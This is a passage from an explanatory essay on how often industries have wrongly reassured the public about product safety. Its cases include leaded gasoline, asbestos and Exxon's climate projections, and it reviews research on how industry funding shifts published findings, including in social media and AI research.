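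In other experiments, volunteers ate or breathed measured doses of lead for months and sometimes years. Most reached a balance at which they excreted as much as they took in, and Kehoe concluded that the body could manage the intake. But this balance does not show that the intake was safe, because the amount of lead in the body can level off at a dangerous level. Kehoe's argument may also be older than his data, since Howard recalled in 1960 that Midgley had made it from the outset.

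Kehoe set the threshold for lead poisoning in adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), the level at which a doctor could expect to see symptoms. Because he defined poisoning by visible symptoms, a child who lost a few IQ points but otherwise seemed well would not have counted as poisoned.

### The Kehoe rule

At the 1925 conference, Kehoe promised that if anyone showed that leaded gasoline was an actual danger to the public, its distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". He also said that nobody should throw away such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Historians call this position the *Kehoe rule*, under which a product counts as safe until someone proves that it causes harm. Kehoe did not say who would judge the evidence, how much would be enough, or who would pay to collect it.

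Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, points out that Ethyl stood to gain whether or not its fuel was harmful. The company would have been right to sell the fuel if it was harmless, and otherwise proof of harm would take decades, during which the company would keep its profits and the public would bear the harm.

The seller has a larger advantage if it also controls the research. A study that finds no harm is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have detected any harm that existed. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real hazard and never raises a false alarm, a clean result is five times as probable when the product is safe as when it is dangerous. If the chance of detection is only 5%, a clean result is about 1.05 times as probable, so it is almost no evidence of safety. Under the Kehoe rule, a clean result from either study keeps the product on sale, so a seller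 that chooses the studies has little reason to pay for one that could detect harm. The 1926 study had almost no chance of detecting slow damage to children, since its subjects were all working men.

The opposite rule, which a hospital doctor at the conference supported, was also flawed. He wanted leaded gasoline kept off the market until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. J. F. Cole, who defended the additive in 1975, objected that no study can prove this, and as a point of logic he was right. The 1926 committee had proposed a workable compromise, in which sales would continue while the government paid for further study. Kehoe advised that the industry should pay instead, and the Public Health Service agreed. The European Environment Agency notes that scientists did virtually no independent research for several decades afterwards. The lack of independent research probably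 did more to protect leaded gasoline than Kehoe's rule did, because independent researchers might have met his demand for proof much sooner.

### Patterson and the natural level of lead

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air, the water and even his own hair was contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep it out. The same contamination had distorted Kehoe's measurements, making lead seem naturally present everywhere.

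In 1965 Patterson published his estimate that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about a two-thousandth of the level in cities at the time. Kehoe had mistaken typical twentieth-century lead levels for natural ones. Patterson and others later found further evidence in Greenland ice, where layers formed after industrialisation contained far more lead than older ones.

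Kehoe was one of the scientists who reviewed the paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the subject and recommended publishing the paper so that Patterson could display his faults. But he also wrote that the issue could not be "swept under the rug". At a hearing in 1966, Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe answered that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive.

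This differs from the tobacco files, where private findings contradicted public denials. Kehoe may well have believed what he said. His letter to the journal matched his testimony, and a man who knew he was wrong might have tried to keep Patterson's paper out of print. The letter is not conclusive, because he was writing to an editor, not confiding in his employer. He also told Muskie that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen, without mentioning that his laboratory had sampled fewer industrial sites in later years. Needleman, who reproduces the letter, is not a neutral witness, since he spent years in conflict with the lead industry. But if Kehoe was sincere, only proper measurements of lead by someone else could expose his error.

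Doing so hurt Patterson's career. He told Needleman in a 1992 letter that people from Ethyl had visited him and tried to buy him out with research money. He answered with a lecture predicting that science would shut down their operations. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some of his university's trustees pressed his department chairman to dismiss him. When the National Academy of Sciences assembled a panel on airborne lead a few years later, it left him out and asked a DuPont scientist to write two important sections. The lead industry publicised the panel's 1972 report as a vindication.

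### Phase-out

The US Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and carmakers planned to meet its limits on exhaust fumes with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it could support unleaded fuel without hurting its own business. Converters alone would have removed lead only as old cars wore out. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to move faster to protect public health, and gave much of the work to two recent graduates, Bridbord and Hanson, who later described it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). A lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. An industry delegation told the agency's head that lead was an essential mineral. Opponents also warned that the EPA's rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but by Bridbord and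 Hanson's account only one small, older refinery closed, purportedly because of the rule.

The EPA issued its rule in December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980. Ethyl sued, and three appeals judges struck the rule down. In March 1976 the full court restored it, holding that the Clean Air Act allowed precautions without proof of actual harm. The Kehoe rule thus lost its legal force before anyone had produced the proof it required. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that relatively low levels of lead reduced children's IQ.

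The evidence came from Herbert Needleman, the psychiatrist who later wrote about Kehoe. Blood tests mostly show recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected baby teeth, which store lead for years, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. None of the children they compared had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Those with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests of intelligence and language and behaved worse in class, even after the researchers allowed for social background and other differences. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a second investigation. Both investigations cleared him, and researchers in other countries found similar effects.

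The EPA cut the lead allowed in gasoline to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986, and the United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from about 15 µg/dL in 1978 to 3.6 in the 1990s. Less lead in paint and food contributed, but the fall closely followed the decline in leaded gasoline, and studies on six continents found the same pattern. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, but many small aircraft still use it.

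### Counting the harm

Later research found no safe threshold, and the first few micrograms appear to do the most damage. One study described in *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* estimated that children lost 7.4 IQ points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. Most of the loss occurs at levels Kehoe had declared harmless. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 µg/dL for people before industrialisation, one five-thousandth of Kehoe's threshold for adults.

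The best-known estimate of the total harm comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They began with national surveys that measured blood lead in 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so they worked out how children's blood lead had varied with leaded gasoline sales, and used sales records to estimate levels back to 1940. They then multiplied the number of people at each level by the IQ loss that an international study had linked to it. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each, and that more than 170 million of them had blood lead above 5 µg/dL in early childhood. By their estimate, people born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

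That group grew up before the surveys began, so its figure depends on the assumption that gasoline sales and blood lead moved together in the 1960s as they did later. The total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, but *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes all of it to leaded gasoline. McFarland and colleagues do not divide the loss by source, but they consider gasoline the dominant source of exposure from the 1940s until the late 1980s.

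## How often have industries been wrong about safety, and how often have warnings been false?

The histories of tobacco and leaded gasoline show that an industry can deny a real hazard for decades, but we cannot infer from them how often industry reassurances are wrong. Both cases are famous because the products were dangerous. Lawsuits and campaigns made the companies' papers public, and historians had a reason to read them, but hardly anyone writes the history of a company that correctly called its product safe.

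Suppose critics question the safety of 1,000 products, every manufacturer replies that its product is safe, and 50 of the products are in fact dangerous. A historian who studies only the dangerous products will find a false reassurance in every case, although 950 of the 1,000 reassurances were true. The historian would find the same thing if 500 of the products had been dangerous. To learn how often such reassurances are false, someone has to count the safe products too.

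Some writers compare AI to tobacco without checking how typical the tobacco industry was. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies are misleading the public as earlier industries did, and sees no reason to assume they are different. She refers readers to a European Environment Agency collection of case studies, nearly all about hazards that turned out to be real. Her point that technology companies fund academics who study their products is stronger, because it concerns the AI industry directly and does not depend on tobacco being typical.

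### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. In 1930 a British government survey found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers it examined, and Britain soon regulated factory dust. Specialists therefore knew about the disease, but American manufacturers tried to keep it out of the news. In 1935 the editor of a trade magazine asked Sumner Simpson, president of Raybestos-Manhattan, whether she could publish something about asbestosis. On 1 October Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the manufacturer Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown wrote back that he agreed.

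The next year a group of companies paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to test asbestos dust on animals. The agreement gave the companies ownership of the results and the right to decide whether to publish them. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told the sponsors that most of a small group of mice that had breathed asbestos had developed lung tumours. He did not consider the experiment conclusive, and he died in 1946 without publishing it. The sponsors insisted on removing the references to cancer before the laboratory published its work in 1951.

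A result from a few mice was weak evidence, and a company could reasonably have waited for a better experiment. But because the sponsors removed the tumour findings from the published report, other scientists did not know there was a result to check. Simpson's letters became known only in the 1970s, when sick workers sued.

### Exxon's projections

Fossil fuels allow a more exact comparison, because Exxon's scientists recorded how much warming they expected, and their projections can be checked against the warming that followed. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes gathered all the known projections of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists built or ran, usually with academics, and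 the other four from outside research.

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen projections that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues report that 63 to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate. The lower figure is 10 out of 16, and the higher is 10 out of 12 because it counts several scenarios from the same source as one projection.

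A projection passed this test if it differed from the measured warming by no more than the margin of error, so vague projections, which have wide margins, passed more easily. Supran and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the academic and government ones averaged 69%. The earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero.

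Exxon's public statements about climate science differed sharply from its internal research. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C between the two concentrations. Between 1979 and 1985, company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would be detectable, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainty limited any objective judgement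 of the human role.

Whether these statements were dishonest depends on how confident Exxon's scientists were at the time, not just on the accuracy of their projections, since nobody at the company could have known in 1982 that the projections would prove right. Raymond and Tillerson described far more doubt than the scientists had reported. The scientists' projections had an average uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for the independent ones, and ruled out the possibility that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming.

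Unlike the tobacco companies, Exxon let its scientists publish much of their work, and independent researchers reached the same conclusions. Anyone who followed the journals could have known as much as the company did, so its statements mainly misled people who relied on newspapers and advertisements. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, and the university record of Supran and colleagues' study lists a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Readers can discount the researchers' conclusions about motive for these reasons, but the documents and temperature records are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

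The asbestos and Exxon cases strengthen the evidence of corporate denial but don't make it more representative, because they are well known for the same reason as tobacco and lead.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation keep their own lists. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) collects warnings that the council considers baseless, so it has the opposite bias. The council has also taken money from food and chemical companies.

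Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) compared claims of this kind with later science. It appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, the volume that Guest cites. The first volume covered only hazards that governments had been slow to act on. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms and traced 28 of them at least partly to the council's review.

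They set a strict test. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
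| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms led to a long American delay in approving irradiated food, the planting of extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976. Only the saccharin and irradiation alarms involved suspicion of an industry's product. Vaccine manufacturers stood to gain from the swine flu warning, and two congressmen suggested they might make huge profits. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the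 disease was more common among vaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced because there are so few, but their figures do not support this. They counted four false alarms among 88 warnings, or 5%, but these were all warnings that somebody had already called false, and a rate of false alarms would require a list of all warnings. They also suggest that regulators have concentrated on avoiding unnecessary rules, which would make false alarms rare among regulations even if they were common among warnings. The review does show that people who dismiss a warning are often wrong. Hansen and Tickner judged that at least 28 of the 88 dismissed warnings, nearly a third, concerned real risks, including damage to the ozone layer, global warming and the industrial chemicals called PCBs.

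Counting only cases in which a government acted also excludes some costly mistakes. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is one of the eleven unregulated cases. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although studies had not found that it caused any, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Counting all eleven as false alarms would raise the total from four to fifteen, which is probably too high because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

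The strongest published objection to the count of four comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox replied that the criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by counting regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Tickner had also advocated precautionary regulation for years before the review, so people who distrust the council's list because of its funding have some reason to be wary of his sorting too.

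The 32 unsettled cases could change these results most, and the evidence on some has shifted since 2013. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phones were not associated with brain cancer, even among people who had used them for ten years or more. For Teflon, the evidence of harm has grown. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans.

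### Two reassurances that held up

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. Large studies in several countries then found no association, and reviewers found serious flaws in the studies that had reported one. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's suggestion of a link in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

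The manufacturers of the MMR vaccine had a financial stake in saying that it was safe, and they were right. Wakefield had a stake too, since lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers paid him more than £400,000 and he had applied for a patent on a rival measles vaccine. Research that neither side controlled settled the question. The public lacked such research on lead during the decades when Robert Kehoe's laboratory did most of the studies.

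Saccharin is the better test of industry's safety claims, because regulators disagreed with them. In 1977, the United States required a warning on products containing saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats in experiments. A trade association for diet foods had run advertisements ridiculing the experiments for the enormous doses the rats received. Scientists later worked out how saccharin causes the tumours, and most now agree that the process does not occur in people. Congress dropped the warning in 2000.

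Tobacco companies had also dismissed animal experiments as irrelevant to people, and they were wrong. An outsider could not have told from the argument alone which industry to believe. Hansen and Tickner point out that nobody could have known in 1977 that the rats were a special case, so the saccharin industry was right partly by luck.

### Why nobody can compute a rate

The best available count comes from the sociologist Allan Mazur, who took 31 health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies over technology. Lawless compiled the collection before many of the disputes were settled, and Mazur later judged each warning against about thirty years of further evidence. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false. With so few cases, the true rate of false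 alarms among warnings of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the true warnings at the time. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. The effort people put into publicising a warning was unrelated to whether it proved true. These signs are only a rough guide, since Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was not working at a scientific institution.

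Mazur counted warnings, not reassurances, but if manufacturers had disputed all 31 warnings, industry would have been wrong 18 times, or 58% of the time. At that rate, nobody could rely on a company's word, but a denial wouldn't be proof of danger either. The figure also covers only disputes that reached the American news half a century ago, and it depends on one man's judgement. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book for seven alleged false alarms, none of which they accept as false. For example, Resources describes the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner consider the evidence unsettled.

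Nobody has a full list of industry reassurances about safety, because when a company says something is safe and nothing goes wrong, courts usually don't demand its files and journalists usually don't return to the story. It is also unclear how to count reassurances. The tobacco industry's denials could count as one false reassurance, one per company, or thousands if each advertisement counts separately, and the rate of false reassurances would change accordingly.

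Prescription drugs come closest to having a complete list of products to check, because American law requires manufacturers to submit each new drug for approval. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed up all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the Food and Drug Administration had approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 71 of them (32%) were later withdrawn, given a new warning of the most serious kind or named in a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn. All 222 had already passed trials that regulators reviewed, a requirement most industries have never had to meet.

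Even a complete list of safety claims and warnings would need decades of follow-up to show how many were wrong. Cancers caused by asbestos often appear 30 or 40 years after a worker first breathes the dust, so someone who checked the manufacturers' reassurances after ten years would have judged many of them true.

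## How much does industry funding change what research finds?

Researchers can measure the funding effect, although nobody can say how often industry reassurances turn out to be false. They collect all the studies they can find on one question, sort them by funder, and compare how often each group's conclusions favour the industry. Study quality could explain any difference between the groups, so the researchers also score each study's quality and check whether the difference persists among studies of similar quality.

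### Reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published the best-known measurement in 1998, a study of review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Review articles summarise existing research, so reviewers of one subject have much the same evidence, and different data are unlikely to explain a sharp disagreement between them. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13%) did.

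Barnes and Bero expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Among the industry-affiliated reviews, 29 found no harm and 2 did not, which gives odds of 14.5. Among the other reviews, 10 found no harm and 65 did not, which gives odds of about 0.15. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 94. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* gives a ratio of 88.4 after adjusting for quality, peer review, subject and year of publication, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide mainly because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion from the rest. If two more had done so, the unadjusted ratio would have fallen by more than half.

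Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94% compared with 13%). The BMJ's news item and Bero's chapter both describe the odds ratio of 88 roughly as if it meant 88 times as likely, which is impossible when the lower probability is 13%. The same error may affect newer research. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to favour meat products, but the analysis used logistic regression, which produces odds ratios.

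Barnes and Bero found no sign that a review's quality affected its conclusion, but the confidence interval for quality ran from less than 0.1 to 67.5, so they could have missed a large effect. They also could not tell whether the industry's money had changed anyone's mind or had gone to people who already doubted the danger. Readers at the time could seldom have taken either possibility into account, because three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding.

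### Drug and device trials

Tobacco is an extreme case. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The current version of its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, dates from 2017, and Bero is one of its five authors. The review uses risk ratios, which divide one percentage by another and so avoid the confusion over odds. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

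| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

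If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 implies that 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would. This difference is real but far smaller than the sevenfold gap in the reviews of passive smoking. The figure for harms matters most for understatement, and it is the least certain. It comes from only four papers, and the interval runs from sponsored studies being a third less likely to report favourable results on harms to being nearly three times as likely.

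Sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A careful reader who relied on those checks would therefore not have noticed the funding effect. Comparing each study's conclusions with its results would have helped more, since the two agreed less often when a company had paid for the study.

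Companies might get better results for the innocent reason that they fund trials of products they already expect to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this explanation by comparing trials that studied the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials that had other funding. Overall, a drug appeared 49% more effective in trials sponsored by its manufacturer than in other trials against the same competitors.

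Oostrom found that companies did tend to test more effective drugs, as the innocent explanation holds, and to compare them with weaker ones. But she held both factors constant, so neither can explain the 49%. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient did not explain it either. Most of the effect came from selective publication, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly in advance. Her study is the best evidence that sponsorship itself changes the published record, though it covers only antidepressants and antipsychotics and measures their benefits, not their harms.

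Education research has a similar problem. Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises work by Rebecca Wolf and colleagues, who found that teaching programmes appeared substantially more effective when their developers had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. The difference was not simply due to better programmes. In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf attributes some cases to fraud but says developers generally believe in their products and want a study that makes them look good.

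### The dispute over bisphenol A

Research on chemical safety is closer to research on tobacco and lead because it tests whether a product does harm. Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts leach into food. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes published *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, a review of experiments that exposed animals to low doses. By vom Saal's count, 94 of 104 government-funded studies (90%) reported effects, compared with none of the 11 funded by industry.

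Vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, responded to a Harvard Center for Risk Analysis report that had called the evidence for low-dose effects of bisphenol A very weak. They pointed out that the American Plastics Council had paid for the report and that it covered only 19 of the many available studies.

Chance cannot explain the difference. If industry laboratories had been as likely to find effects as government-funded ones, the odds against eleven negative results in a row would have been more than a hundred billion to one. But the two groups also used different methods. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* calls it naive to attribute the disagreement to funding. Companies mostly run standardised tests because regulators require them, whereas university scientists explore new biological mechanisms, often with few animals. Small experiments are more prone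 to chance findings, and journals tend to favour positive results, so some of the 94 reported effects may not be real.

Critics of the industry studies replied that the standardised tests were out of date and could not detect many of the effects. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objects that regulators relied on a few industry-funded studies because they followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for conducting and recording tests. A laboratory can follow these rules and still use a test that would miss the harm.

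Because funding and method were so closely linked, the count cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show which group was right. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000. This supports the scientists who had reported effects at low doses, though Germany's risk assessment agency disputed the new limit.

### Bias without fraud

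A company can influence what research finds without anyone falsifying data, starting with which questions it funds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, much as tobacco companies had paid for studies of other causes of lung cancer. A company can also choose a comparison that suits it, as drug firms did when they tested their products against weaker competitors.

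The choice of outcome can also affect what a study finds. Twitter studied whether users' notes on misleading posts reduced the spread of misinformation, and found that people engaged less with a post after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes would have looked much less useful if Twitter had measured total sharing. Experiments in which people give up social media for a few weeks have a similar weakness, because a short break may not undo harm that built up over years.

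Researchers must also decide how strong a result has to be to count. They usually calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as large if there were no real effect, and accept results below 0.05. In a study of its platform's benefits for well-being, Meta accepted anything below 0.1. Researchers studying whether Meta's platforms had affected the 2020 US election were stricter, because they corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They linked leaving the platform to a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015 that rose to 0.076 after correction. They therefore treated the result as not significant, but it would have passed the test used for well-being. The contrast shows how much the choice of threshold can matter, but not that Meta set out to hide harm, since correcting for many outcomes is good practice.

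At the last step, publication, a company can leave out results, and outsiders can rarely see which ones. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by the company on interventions that have failed, although some presumably have.

### Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection

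Funding can bias a whole field even if it doesn't influence any scientist's judgement. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection and illustrate it with a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could also make the problem worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

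Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies began paying him, but their money helped him publish a great deal and become influential, and his method became standard. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

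Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to see whether selection alone could mislead honest scientists. In the model, 20 scientists choose between two options, which can represent a drug and no drug. Patients do better without the drug, with a success rate of 50% instead of 45%. In each round, every scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues. But the scientists measure success differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of the others, most often from someone who runs many trials. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method favors the drug by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points.

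Suppose three scientists each test the drug on 75 patients, and agree that 50% recover without it. They use different methods, and record recovery in 38%, 45% and 52% of the patients who take the drug. Their combined figure is 45%, which is correct. The company then pays the scientist who recorded 52% to test another 100 patients with the same method, which raises the combined figure to 47%.

Then the scientist with the 38% method retires and a newcomer joins. The scientist the company favours now runs 175 of the remaining 250 trials, so the newcomer has a 70% chance of learning the 52% method. Without the company's money, the chance would have been 50%. If the newcomer learns the 52% method, the company also pays for 100 extra trials by that scientist, and the combined figure reaches 51%. The drug now seems better than no treatment, although nobody has lied or changed their method.

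In the full simulations, even modest company funding made the scientists less likely to settle on the better option. Money from a public agency made the bias worse when it went to the most productive scientists, because the company's money had helped some of them become so productive. The agency helped only if it ignored trials that the company had paid for.

The model shows that industrial selection is possible, not how common it is. Its scientists cannot discover that a method is flawed, whereas real cardiologists did, and some of those who led the 1989 trial had industry funding. But selection could explain much of the gap that Barnes and Bero found. The tobacco companies could have chosen reviewers who already had doubts, as they did when they chose Clarence Cook Little. Even if funding changed no reviewer's mind, selection would mislead readers trying to learn whether passive smoking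 is dangerous, because sceptics would write far too many of the industry-supported reviews.

### Social media and AI

Studies of technology research have mostly measured how common industry ties are, not whether those ties affect conclusions. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted an industry tie if an author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or collaborated with their employees. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

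When the researchers also counted editors' ties and estimated those of anonymous reviewers, the proportion rose to about 80%. This measures contact rather than influence, since a paper about X would count if one of its authors had recently written another paper with someone at Microsoft. The researchers disclose that Microsoft has funded a University of Washington centre to which two of them belong.

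Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the idea that companies prefer research that blames users, but the researchers could not tell whether companies had changed what scientists studied or had supported scientists who already had those interests. They also did not test whether papers with industry ties reached different conclusions from other papers on the same subject.

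Research on AI also leaves open whether industry funding affects conclusions about danger. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines how often researchers cite papers with different funders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the topics of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Neither paper measures funding's effect on conclusions.

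The closest thing to a test comes from medical software. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compares four industry-funded studies with 11 others. The software detected 94% of fractures in the funded studies and 89% in the others, but it correctly cleared only 86% of patients without fractures, compared with 90% in the others. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear funding effect in either direction. Independent studies can be hard to find even for products already on sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 50 (38%) of 131 studies of software that analyses images of the eye were independent of the manufacturer.

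No published study appears to have measured whether funding changes conclusions about catastrophic risk from AI. Repeating Barnes and Bero's comparison would require dozens of studies of one well-defined question, as well as a group of authors with no ties to AI companies or to donors who want to reduce the risk.

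## Do people with a stake believe their own low estimates?

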